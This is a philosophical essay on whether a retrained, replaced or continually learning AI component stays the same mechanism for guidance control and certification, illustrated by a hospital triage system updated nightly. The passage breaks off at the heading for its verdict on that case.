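# Whether a Retrained or Continually Learning AI Component Remains the Same Mechanism for Guidance Control

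## Guidance control and the ways a deployed AI component changes

A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the idea most fully in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, as an account of the control that moral responsibility requires. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to actions that people carry out through machines. In their view, an AI system can be part of the process by which a commander attacks a target or a driver gets home.

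A trained model inside a larger human-machine system (the component, for short) seldom stays as it was when someone approved it. Its developers train it further or replace it with a newer version, and some components keep learning while in use. The judgment that the system was fit for use, and that certain named people could answer for it, predates the change. Whether that judgment still holds depends partly on whether the mechanism, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, is still the same one. Few authors have put the question in those terms. Most of the relevant writing is about persons, artifacts in general or product regulation, and applying it to a retrained model takes a further step.

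### Reasons-responsiveness and ownership

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes regulative control, the ability to choose and do something else, from guidance control, which a person has when they steer what actually happens, whether or not any other course was open. Fischer holds that responsibility needs only guidance control, and supports this mostly with examples. In one, from *Responsibility Control Omissions* (Fischer, 1997), a man called Matthew rescues a child. Matthew is so prone to guilt that he could not have done otherwise, but the guilt plays no part in the rescue, and he acts just as he would have without it. Fischer concludes that Matthew deserves praise.

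Fischer and Ravizza test responsiveness to reasons by looking at the mechanism, the kind of process that actually leads to the action. If Matthew could not have done otherwise, it would be odd to test his responsiveness by asking what else he could have done. *Responsibility for Consequences* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), a chapter of the 1998 book, concludes that an agent has guidance control of an action insofar as the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

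Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out two requirements for a mechanism to be "moderately reasons-responsive". First, it must be regularly receptive to reasons, which means that there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has, and recognises, sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. Second, the mechanism must be at least weakly reactive to reasons, which means that in at least one such scenario the agent does otherwise for that reason.

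In their example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose the ticket had cost $5 million and the same kind of mechanism had operated. If the buyer would have seen that price as a sufficient reason not to buy, the mechanism has some receptivity. But if the same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, nobody could make sense of the pattern, and the requirement of regularity excludes it.

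Cyr and Tognazzini explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* why receptivity needs a whole pattern of cases while reactivity needs only one. Fischer and Ravizza think a person can have a blind spot for certain reasons, recognising, for instance, that a broken promise counts against an act but not that another person's pain does. They don't think acting on recognised reasons can be selective in this way, so if a mechanism can react to one incentive to do otherwise, it can react to every such incentive.

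This requires little reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss a man whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and who misses his daughter's wedding, but who would leave the house if it were on fire. They consider him morally responsible for staying at home, though not necessarily blameworthy. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter condition.

The receptivity condition also has a gap. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who can see everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except one person's. Tony meets the condition, since the pattern need not be perfect, yet it seems wrong to blame him for slapping that person. They suggest that the agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. They were writing about people, but the worry applies readily to trained models. A model might respond sensibly across a large test set yet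 miss what matters for one group of patients, and retraining could introduce or fix that failure while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour much the same.

Each clause of these definitions contains the phrase "the same kind of mechanism" because the imagined cases serve to reveal a property of the mechanism that actually operated. Similarly, a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and one finds this out by considering what that lump would do in water, not what a different lump sealed in wax would do. In the cases that Harry Frankfurt made famous, a manipulator stands ready to force a person's choice but never has to step in. As Fischer and Ravizza put it, ordinary practical reasoning operates in what actually happens, and a manipulation mechanism operates only in the alternative scenario. The theorist therefore varies the reasons, keeps the actual kind of mechanism, and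 ignores what the manipulator would have done.

Fischer and Ravizza do not settle how alike two processes must be to belong to one kind, and they concede, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on intuitive and natural ways of telling mechanisms apart, and ask readers to check that they do so consistently. Carl Ginet proposed avoiding the problem by asking about the agent at the time of the action. Fischer and Ravizza's approach may be good enough for the cases in their book, because most people can tell ordinary deliberation from electronic interference with the brain. But nobody has comparable intuitions about whether a neural network is the same mechanism after a month of further training.

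The remaining condition is ownership, which requires that the agent has taken responsibility for the kind of mechanism that produces the action. In Fischer's account, agents do this by coming to see, on the basis of evidence, that their choices are effective in the world and that they are fair targets for praise, resentment and similar attitudes. People normally come to see themselves this way through their moral education. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, and who cannot blame the coin because they adopted the random procedure themselves. Ownership attaches to a kind of mechanism and covers later actions that come from it, so the agent doesn't have to take responsibility again before each action.

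### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven came to guidance control from a dispute about weapons. By the mid-2010s, many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they lacked a detailed theory of what such control was. The two philosophers found compatibilist theories promising. On a compatibilist theory, people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causal explanations. Such a theory does not base responsibility on a special power that only humans have, so responsibility does not automatically disappear when people hand part of a decision to a machine.

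Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account by drawing on work in cognitive science and philosophy of mind that treats human thinking as partly carried out by the body and by tools. Their decisive claim is that if autonomous systems count as part of the decision-making mechanisms through which people act, then the conditions for guidance control can also serve as a basis for conditions on those systems. They do not separately argue that autonomous systems do count as part of these mechanisms. They add that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions that use machine learning.

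Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a soldier uses a method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks that fact if it would report children in the case where they were there, and would not in the case where they were absent. The system's behaviour would also have to differ accordingly if the soldier's moral reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity.

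Both of Nozick's conditionals are about M, so M has the same role as "the same kind of mechanism" in Fischer and Ravizza's account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no rule for deciding when a retrained M is still M.

They do explain why good results are not enough. In a well-known experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and did it well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The classifier was tracking the wrong property, and counting its correct answers on similar photographs would not have revealed this. The tracking condition does allow some error, and how reliable the mechanism must be depends on its purpose. The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. They may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they may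 be bad.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without ill will. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no individual meets both requirements.

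Tracing is looser than ownership in two ways. The person who satisfies it need not be the person who acts, and that person only has to be in a position to understand, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to have actually taken responsibility. The second difference is a drawback when a component changes, because being in a position to understand last year's model does not put anyone in a position to understand this year's.

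### Sameness across cases and sameness through time

"Is it the same mechanism?" can be a question about possible cases or about history. In the first sense, it is about what the same kind of mechanism would have done if the reasons had been different when the system acted. In the second, it is about whether the mechanism that acted in June is of the same kind as the one examiners tested in January. The definitions of receptivity and reactivity deal only with possible cases.

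Engineers can run many of those possible cases with software, which no one can do with a human decision. They can freeze a component, vary its inputs and record what it does, which is roughly how testing before approval works. But the results of testing the frozen January component apply only to that version.

Philosophers of artifacts have terms for the historical question. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes diachronic identity, or persistence through change, from synchronic identity, or sameness at a single time. For example, a young tree persists when it grows into an oak, but a log that burns to ash does not. Ferrario's synchronic question can be about two systems that exist side by side, such as two versions of a face-recognition product at different airports. It is therefore different from the question about possible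 cases, which is about one system in imaginary circumstances.

Fischer and Ravizza require only that the mechanism be of the same kind, not that it be the very same mechanism. An engineer could replace a component with another of the same kind, as someone might replace a worn brake pad with an identical one. A component could also keep its name, owner and place in the system while the way it produces decisions changes a good deal. A theory of when an AI system persists as an artifact is therefore not enough to determine when a mechanism for guidance control persists.

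Guidance control concerns a particular action, so one could in principle find out whether a decision in June came from a reasons-responsive mechanism by examining only the system as it was in June. The system's past matters because the people answerable for it took responsibility for it in January, and the test results also date from January. If the mechanism has since changed in kind, the January tests are no longer evidence that it is responsive, though it may well be. But ownership is itself a condition of guidance control, so if nobody has taken responsibility for the new kind of mechanism, there is no guidance control, however good the component is.

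Someone who relies on a certificate after an update is in effect reasoning like this:

1. The certified kind of mechanism was moderately reasons-responsive, and the people answerable for it had taken responsibility for it.
2. The later action came from that kind of mechanism.
3. So the later action was under guidance control.

The second line is the transfer premise. Neither Fischer and Ravizza nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the argument in this form, but a certifier who lets an old verdict stand after a change has to assume something like it. The argument seems valid as long as "kind" means the same thing in both premises, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. If the kind is broad, such as "software-assisted triage in this department", the second line stays true after almost any update. The first line then becomes doubtful, because a kind that broad has unresponsive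 members, and testing one responsive member does not show that the others are responsive. If the kind is narrow, such as this exact set of learned parameters, the tests support the first line about as well as tests can, but any retraining makes the second line false. An argument for letting a verdict stand needs a way of drawing kinds between these extremes and a reason for drawing them there.

If the transfer premise fails, the old certificate no longer shows that the later action was under control, though it may still have been. Fresh tests, and people who take responsibility for the system in its new state, could independently establish that it was.

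### Five kinds of change

Ferrario treats the need for retraining as part of what AI systems are, because retraining changes their logical and physical make-up and a system that depends on machine learning cannot do without it. However, "retraining" can refer to many different changes, and some changes to a component involve no training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. It adjusts the model's existing weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, so the new model is derived from the old one. In version replacement, the provider replaces one model with another that need not be derived from it. The new model may have a different design and different training data, and may share little with its predecessor except its name and function.

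In continual learning, the component keeps changing while people use it. There may be no particular day on which it became different, and so no obvious occasion to test it again or to decide whether to keep accepting responsibility for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list this among the features that make responsibility harder to secure for AI than for older technology. They argue that nobody can predict precisely how a system that keeps learning from an open environment will behave over time.

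A silent update is a change to a deployed component that its users are not told about. The term describes what users know, not the kind of change, so both fine-tuning and replacement can be silent. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests why silence might matter in itself. A cockpit gauge always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The crew know this and allow for it, so the gauge tracks the fuel for them, but not for a new crew who have not been warned. They do not discuss the reverse case, in which a mechanic corrects the gauge without telling anyone. The gauge is then more accurate, but the experienced crew misjudge their fuel because they still allow for the old error.

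Instructions and stored memory can also change while the weights stay the same. An operator may rewrite the instructions a language model receives before each request, or the system may save notes from earlier sessions and consult them later. It is hard to say whether such changes alter the mechanism or only its circumstances. Instructions look like inputs, which the theory varies while holding the mechanism fixed. But Fischer and Ravizza think that practical reasoning differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning when someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation, so on their view at least some inputs help determine what kind of mechanism is operating. They had human brains in mind, and it is not obvious which of a model's instructions would count as crucial.

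### The hospital triage case

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which several of these changes happen at once. A company supplies the emergency department of a hospital in the European Union with an AI system that sorts incoming patients into low and high priority. The output feeds a triage process that aims to save as many years of life as possible and use emergency resources well. The system performed stably in extensive pre-market testing and received official certification.

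Then an outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the people arriving at the hospital no longer resemble those in the data used to build the system. For about a month, the provider repeatedly updates the system overnight, each time training the core model further on fresh data from the hospital. It also introduces different fairness constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and adds counterfactual explanations to the module that explains the system's outputs. A family might learn from such an explanation that the patient would have received high priority if they had been ten years older and had an illness-severity score below four. In the same period, the hospital's data engineers make further changes through a dedicated software interface, outside the provider's direct oversight.

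A later review of patient charts shows that the explanations and outcomes for different patients now match in an empty, tautological way, and clinicians can no longer use them in conversations with families. The provider insists that the system is still "the same" and points to its stable accuracy. Many clinicians think it is substantially different from the system they were given and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive. Some say they no longer trust it. The dispute reaches the hospital's management, then patient groups and journalists. It also matters beyond the hospital because the provider has licensed the system to twelve healthcare institutions in the country.

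Ferrario calls the case a real-world one but names neither the hospital nor the company, so it is more useful as a worked example than as evidence of how often such cases occur. In a small inconsistency, Ferrario describes accuracy as holding steady but later, when applying the paper's own theory to the case, mentions an "observed accuracy drop". The version with stable accuracy is more instructive because it leaves the provider with a serious argument.

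The overnight retraining is fine-tuning, repeated so often that it comes close to continual learning. The new constraints and explanations look more like a change of version. It is unclear whether any of these changes were silent, because Ferrario does not record what the clinicians were told or how much the provider knew of the engineers' work. Suppose that at the end of the month the department gives an older patient low priority, based partly on the system's output. The provider relies on the transfer premise to argue that the certificate covers that decision, and cites stable accuracy as evidence for the premise. But accuracy measures how often the outputs are right, and the wolf and husky classifier was usually right too. The model could have come to rely on different features of the patients while its accuracy stayed the same.

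Tracing is no easier to establish. The provider knew about the retraining but did not directly oversee the engineers' work. The engineers knew their own modifications but may not have known what each night's training had done to the model. The clinicians, who had to explain the decisions to families, learned from old charts that something had changed.

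## The strict view: every retraining makes a new mechanism

On the strict view, any change to a component's parameters or code makes a new mechanism, so the transfer premise is false for every action that follows an update, however small. Many of the clinicians in the triage case thought that a month of updates had left them with a substantially different system, but on this view they already had a different one after the first night. Most writers on guidance control have not defended the strict view. Its best arguments come from metaphysics and early work on learning machines, and they need some adapting.

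### Parameters, dispositions and parts

Reasons-responsiveness is a disposition, as solubility is. In a frozen model, the parameters and the code that runs them determine how the model would respond to every possible input. If someone changes the parameters, any of those responses may change, including responses to inputs that nobody had in mind.

Engineers could limit the effects of a change in some older software. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, contrasts expert systems with neural networks. An expert system stores what it has learned as explicit rules, which a person can read and correct one at a time. A neural network spreads the same information over the strengths of its connections, so engineers have to infer it from the network's outputs on test inputs. Researchers can now inspect networks to some extent, but a provider that retrains a triage model on respiratory patients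 still can't identify the part that handles chest pain and show that the training didn't change it.

The strict view also gives a clear answer where Fischer and Ravizza give none. Fischer doubts that Ginet's proposal avoids the problem, because one would still need criteria for picking out the agent "as he actually was". For a trained component, the strict view supplies a criterion that an engineer can apply by comparing two files.

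However, two parameter files can differ even when the networks they specify have the same dispositions. If an engineer swapped two neurons in the same layer of a simple network, along with all their connections, the list of parameters would change, but the network would still compute the same output for every input. If mechanisms matter because of their dispositions, the two lists describe one mechanism. A defender of the strict view could therefore revise it to say that two versions are the same mechanism only if they would respond alike to every possible input. Retraining would nearly always produce a new mechanism by this test too.

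Metaphysicians have a similarly strict doctrine about objects, called mereological essentialism. *Mereological Essentialism Restricted* explains that, on this doctrine, anything that is ever part of a whole must remain part of it for as long as the whole exists. Roderick Chisholm applied this to ordinary things such as ships, trees and cars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), he softened the result by distinguishing strict identity from identity in a "loose and popular" sense. A cup that loses its handle is strictly a different object, but it is loosely the same cup because a succession of suitably related objects has stood in for the cup throughout.

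The provider and the clinicians could both be right on a view like this. "The triage system" would loosely name a series of models, each standing in for the system until the next update, though strictly speaking each update would produce a new model. The provider and the clinicians would still need to decide whether responsibility requires loose or strict sameness.

It is less clear that a parameter is a part. The theory of parts and wholes allows abstract parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), the letter "m" is part of the word "mereology". But the letter "e" occurs in that word twice, and philosophers disagree about how one thing could be part of another twice. A large network raises the same puzzle, since many of its parameters may have the same value. One could avoid this by treating each parameter as a position in the network that holds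 a value. But then ordinary fine-tuning changes only the values and leaves every position in place, so a mereological essentialist could accept that the retrained model is the same object.

Physical parts don't support the strict view any better. When an engineer copies a model to another server, the copy gives the same responses but has none of the original's physical parts. Mereological essentialism is therefore useful mainly as a comparison, and the case for the strict view has to rest on dispositions.

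### Small changes that add up

The obvious objection to the strict view is that an update which changes almost nothing leaves the mechanism as it was. Suppose a certifier counts a new version as the same mechanism as its predecessor if the two agree on at least 98 per cent of a fixed set of yes-or-no cases, such as whether a patient gets high priority. The figure is only an illustration, and how many answers real fine-tuning changes has to be measured. If the provider updates the model every night for 30 nights, and each version disagrees with the previous one on exactly 2 per cent of cases, every update passes.

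In the worst case, each update flips answers that no earlier update has changed. After 30 updates, the model's answers differ from the original's in 60 per cent of cases, and after 50 they differ in every case.

Real updates would sometimes flip an answer back. Suppose instead that each update flips each answer with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of everything else. An answer then matches the original if it has flipped an even number of times. Let *a*ₙ be the expected share of answers that match the original after *n* updates. A matching answer still matches after the next update if it doesn't flip, and a non-matching answer comes to match if it does, so:

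*a*ₙ₊₁ = 0.98*a*ₙ + 0.02(1 − *a*ₙ) = 0.02 + 0.96*a*ₙ

Since *a*₀ = 1, this gives *a*ₙ = (1 + 0.96ⁿ)/2. After 30 updates, 0.96³⁰ is about 0.29, so about 65 per cent of answers match.

| Updates | Expected disagreement with the original, random flips | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 20% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% |
| 50 | 44% | 100% |

If updates flip answers at random, disagreement with the original levels off at 50 per cent, where knowing the original's answer no longer helps in guessing the current one. If every update flips the same few answers back and forth, disagreement stays tiny. Both histories can satisfy the 98 per cent rule, because it compares only adjacent versions.

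The best argument for the strict view is that identity is transitive, but being similar enough isn't. If A is B and B is C, then A is C. Being of the same kind is also transitive, as long as each mechanism belongs to only one kind at a given level of description. Applying the certifier's rule to each version and the next implies that the thirtieth version is the same mechanism as the original, but applying it directly to those two versions implies that they are different mechanisms. Any threshold below 100 per cent can produce this contradiction, so only requiring complete agreement rules it out.

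The contradiction refutes the 98 per cent rule as a definition of sameness, but it doesn't show that every update makes a new mechanism. The break might come at one of the thirty updates, or it might have no exact location, just as no particular hair's loss makes someone bald. A fixed standard such as "meets this specification" also avoids the contradiction while allowing for change, because each version either meets it or doesn't, regardless of whether the versions before and after it do.

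The drift is also limited if the cases have right answers and the provider keeps checking the component's answers against them. On a yes-or-no case, two versions can disagree only if one of them is wrong. If both are right 90 per cent of the time, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent of cases, so a divergence of 35 per cent would show up as a loss of accuracy. This gives a provider with stable accuracy limited reassurance, because 20 per cent is still ten times what the rule allowed for a single update, and in triage it may be impossible to say afterwards which priority was right.

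Continual learning makes the problem worse. A component that learns from every patient might be updated thirty times in a morning. On the strict view, each update creates a new mechanism, some of these mechanisms produce only one decision, and any test results are out of date by the time someone reads them. Ownership becomes almost impossible, because nobody can take responsibility for a mechanism that exists only between one patient and the next. They can't take responsibility for a broader kind that covers all these mechanisms either, because the strict view doesn't allow for broader kinds.

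### Machines whose rules change in use

Matthias reached a similar conclusion without discussing the identity of mechanisms. The argument starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, in a sense inspired by Fischer and Ravizza. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave in normal use. Common knowledge can serve as the manual, as it does for a candle. People who burn their house down with a properly made candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

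A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be justly held responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap. Matthias also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

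In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns a building's traffic patterns to reduce waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. It may be possible to prove that the algorithm will eventually converge on the shortest overall waiting time, but such a proof doesn't rule out errors along the way, which the designers have to permit because the system learns by trial and error. In another example, an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a small child while running around the flat.

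The strict view can explain what went wrong, since it implies that the mechanism that stranded the executive was not the one the manufacturer had tested. Matthias comes close to this view in distinguishing networks that have finished training, which people can at least probe with test patterns, from those that keep learning. What a continually learning network has stored "cannot be fully checked, even indirectly, because it always changes."

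But Matthias requires more control than Fischer and Ravizza do. He holds that a responsible agent must know the particular facts and be able to choose among alternatives, which is close to regulative control. Guidance control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it, also does not require anyone to predict each output. A manufacturer who knows that its lifts occasionally strand people while adapting to a building arguably understands them well enough to meet the first half of the tracing condition.

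Matthias rejects this sort of statistical knowledge because, even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, there is no guarantee against errors. That standard seems too demanding, since nobody can give such a guarantee for a frozen network or a human lift operator either. Matthias also concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual fails to warn of the dangers. The responsibility gap then concerns the particular incident, and someone may still have to answer for the decision to put the machine into use.

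Another of Matthias's cases raises a problem for the strict view. A vehicle on Mars records video images of the ground it crosses, along with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the decision depended on facts the vehicle gathered after landing. The vehicle could learn these facts without any change to its code or trained parameters. If the strict view defines a mechanism only by its code and parameters, the vehicle would then remain the same mechanism throughout. If defenders add stored data to the definition, every saved image makes a new mechanism, as does every note that a language model keeps from an earlier conversation.

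### One approved system in many hospitals

A learning component can also diverge from its copies. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish locked medical systems, whose parameters are fixed before clinical use, from adaptive ones, which keep learning. When they wrote, regulators had approved only locked systems. They argue that discussions of adaptive systems had focused on change over time (diachronic evolution) and neglected the differences that emerge between copies at different sites (synchronic variation).

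Hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and data collection. Even small differences in data can greatly change what an algorithm learns, so copies that each learn from their own site will probably, eventually, produce different outputs from the same patient's data. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that regulators should monitor every copy, which would be expensive. They add that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will fail catastrophically and undermine support for the rest.

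The provider in the triage case had licensed its system to twelve institutions. If all twelve retrained their copies nightly on their own patients, then under the strict view a 30-day month would produce 360 new mechanisms, all descended from one certified system. By the end of the month, 60 independent updates would separate any two institutions' versions, 30 for each. On the random-flip assumption, the two versions would disagree on about 46 per cent of cases, which is more often than either would disagree with the original.

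The copies threaten the certificate because they come to respond differently, not because there are several of them. Several copies can be of one kind, just as two lifts can be of the same kind without being the same lift. The number matters when the question is whether something is the same individual. When an amoeba divides, the two new amoebae have an equal claim to be the original, but they can't both be it, since they are not each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a hard case for several theories of identity.

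Some of those differences would matter a great deal. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system that predicted deaths among emergency patients with pneumonia and learned from a misleading correlation to classify those with asthma as low risk. An adaptive system could pick up an error like this after approval. It could also suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly drops. In terms of guidance control, the mechanism might no longer recognise a reason that it once did. The strict view would void the old certificate after any such change, but also after every harmless update.

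Manufacturers can sometimes prevent copies from diverging by using federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model while their data stay on site. The shared model still changes, so on the strict view each update makes one new mechanism for all twelve hospitals instead of twelve different ones. Sharing a model would make it simpler to say who is responsible for what, but Hatherley and Sparrow warn that it may serve some groups of patients worse than a local model would, and that some hospitals could not afford the computing infrastructure.

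### Brains, kinds and guided learning

Human brains change constantly too. If any physical change made a new mechanism, people would never act from a mechanism they had already taken responsibility for, so nobody would have guidance control of anything. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by speaking of kinds of mechanism, and they don't picture a mechanism as a mechanical object.

Strictness about brains would also make it impossible to test for responsiveness. A buyer who sees a different price on a concert ticket is in a different brain state, so no imagined case with a different price could contain exactly the same physical mechanism. A defender of the strict view could fairly reply that engineers can keep every parameter of a frozen model fixed while they vary its inputs, so one could be strict about components and relaxed about brains. But this double standard needs a justification,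 and being able to apply a strict test to software doesn't show that responsibility depends on passing it.

Peter van Inwagen proposed a similarly strict rule for events, that an event in an imagined case is the same as an actual one only if it has the same causes. Fischer (1982) doubted this in *Responsibility and Control*, a paper that shares its title with the later book. He thought it would be odd to say that a different attack on Pearl Harbor had taken place if the Emperor of Japan had ordered it in different words. But he admitted that it was hard to see how to settle the matter.

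Fischer's other objection applies more directly to retraining. In his example, Jones votes for Reagan on his own, but a hidden computer would have forced him to do so if he had leaned towards Carter. Van Inwagen's rule implies that the forced vote would have been a different event, so Jones could have avoided the particular vote he cast. Fischer replies that this gives Jones no control of the relevant sort, because the forced vote wouldn't have come from his own practical reasoning. So the strict rule might be true of events and still be no help in deciding who has control. Likewise, someone could grant that a retrained component is strictly a new mechanism and still not know whether anyone had lost control of it.

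A defender might answer that people guide their own learning. Someone who decides to become more patient can look for occasions to practise, notice lapses and reconsider the project. The person's own practical reasoning directs the change, which is a reason to think the kind of mechanism survives. A triage model does not direct its overnight retraining. If it learns in use, then as Matthias puts it, its programmer has transferred part of the control to the environment.

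This difference is real, but it doesn't support the strict view. People also change through ageing, grief and the habits of those around them, mostly without guiding the process, and nobody concludes that they have a new mechanism each time. People also often guide retraining. A provider can select the data, test the result and discard a version it doesn't like. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine clinicians who choose what to enter into an adaptive system to steer its development, much as people try to manage their Netflix recommendations. If guidance matters, it favours careful retraining over leaving a system to drift, but the strict view treats both alike.

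### Comparing each version with the certified original

Certifiers could keep what is right in the argument from gradual change by adopting a milder rule that compares every version with the certified original instead of with its predecessor. If the threshold is 98 per cent agreement, no version that passes can differ from the original on more than 2 per cent of the test cases, however many updates came before it. With random flips, the second update would probably fail, since by then the expected disagreement is almost 4 per cent. The rule also limits divergence between hospitals, because two copies that each pass can differ on at most 4 per cent of the test cases.

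Closeness to the original is still not transitive, but this no longer matters, because the rule compares each version directly with the original rather than with the version before it. The rule is also practical for software, as it could never be for people, because a provider can store the certified version and run it beside the current one on the same patients. Lawyers could make the same comparison when reviewing a weapon that keeps learning after its approval.

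However, a low overall rate of disagreement can hide large changes within one group. If the two versions disagree on 2 per cent of 10,000 patients, 200 people are affected. If 500 of the patients are older people with respiratory disease, all 200 could be in that group, and the new version would still pass despite treating 40 per cent of them differently. A certifier would need separate thresholds for the groups and reasons that matter most, and choosing them is partly a moral judgment.

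The rule also penalises improvement. A version that corrects 5 per cent of the original's answers and changes nothing else fails, while one that introduces new errors in 1 per cent of cases passes. In the triage case, the certified original had learned from the mix of patients before the outbreak, so agreement with it might no longer mean that a new version works well.

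## The functional view: the mechanism lasts while it does the same job equally well

On the functional view, a mechanism remains the same as long as it does the same job equally well, however much its parameters change. People often think about machines this way, regarding a repaired clock as the same clock if it still keeps time. A certifier could therefore check whether the new version does the job as well as the old one did, instead of comparing their answers one by one. Ferrario has developed a version of this view for AI systems, starting from a general account of artifacts.

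### Function, operational principle and normal configuration

Function alone is a weak test of sameness. The philosopher David Wiggins objected that clocks can work by radically different mechanisms, so their shared function of telling the time does not reveal what any one of them is. Carrara and Vermaas (2008), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, reply that one can combine an artifact's function with its other features into what they call "function+". They suggest adding two ideas from engineering.

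An artifact's operational principle is the way its characteristic parts work together to achieve its purpose. A wing, for example, generates lift because of its shape, especially its sharp trailing edge, when it meets the air at an angle. An artifact's normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that people agree best embodies the principle. For a car, this is four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front. Two airliners with different numbers of seats can share an operational principle and a normal configuration, which makes them technologically identical though physically different.

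Carrara and Vermaas do not insist on this combination. They ask what kind of thing an artifact is, and they prefer the stricter test of physical identity where they can use it. They also point out that an object's function can change while the object stays the same. For example, some old flatirons now serve as doorstops. If an artifact's function is whatever people use it for, those flatirons now persist as doorstops rather than as irons, although nobody altered the metal.

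A hospital could change a triage model's job without retraining it, by using its scores to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. The model would still be the same mechanism under the strict view, because its parameters are the same, but not under the functional view. The functional view's result seems better for a certifier, because nobody tested the model for that use.

### Ferrario's criterion

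Ferrario thinks AI systems generally lack standard configurations, and that their operational principles vary with the norms of the place where people use them. In Ferrario's version, trustworthiness does the work of both. The criterion uses three terms:

- The *techno-function* is the technical capability that the designers intend, in a form such as "to predict X using Y". Designers can describe it broadly or narrowly, and a narrower description picks out a smaller kind of system.
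- The *trustworthiness profile* is the set of commitments, or "contracts", that the system must keep in order to function correctly in its setting. One contract might require accuracy above 90 per cent, and another a false positive rate of at most 7.5 per cent in every demographic group.
- The *trustworthiness level* is a number that summarises how well the system is meeting those commitments at a given time.

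A system persists between two times if and only if it has the same techno-function, the same trustworthiness profile and the same trustworthiness level at both. In symbols, let *x*(*t*) be the state of system *x* at time *t*, let φ be the kind that its techno-function picks out, and let τ(*t*) be its trustworthiness level. Then for any two times after deployment:

*x*(*t*₁) =φ *x*(*t*₂) if and only if *x*(*t*₁) and *x*(*t*₂) both belong to φ, their profiles are equal, and τ(*t*₁) = τ(*t*₂).

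Ferrario gives a toy example in which accuracy is the only commitment. The system's level is 1 if its accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90, and 0 otherwise. A system that drops from 97 to 91 per cent persists, but one that drops from 91 to 89 does not. Ferrario requires equal levels rather than close ones because closeness is not transitive, which is also why the 98 per cent rule for gradual change failed.

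Parameters do not appear in the criterion, so retraining alone does not end a system. But one of Ferrario's examples does not fit the formula. A fitness app develops a bug that gives some users worse workouts, and its level falls. Engineers replace the model, keep the profile and restore the level. Ferrario concludes that the app did not persist, so the company has some justification for selling it as new. However, the formula compares only two points in time, and if those are before the bug and after the repair, the app meets every condition for persisting.

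The verdict also depends on a requirement, which Ferrario states only briefly, that a continuous "functional and operational" path connect the two times. Ferrario compares the app to a watch that someone takes apart and reassembles, which on this theory is a different watch made of the same parts. Oddly, this means that if a bad update lowers a system's level for one night and the provider restores the old file in the morning, the hospital has a different system from the one it had the day before. Guidance control can avoid this result because it requires only the same kind of mechanism, and a kind can stop operating and start again.

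### The verdict on the triage case

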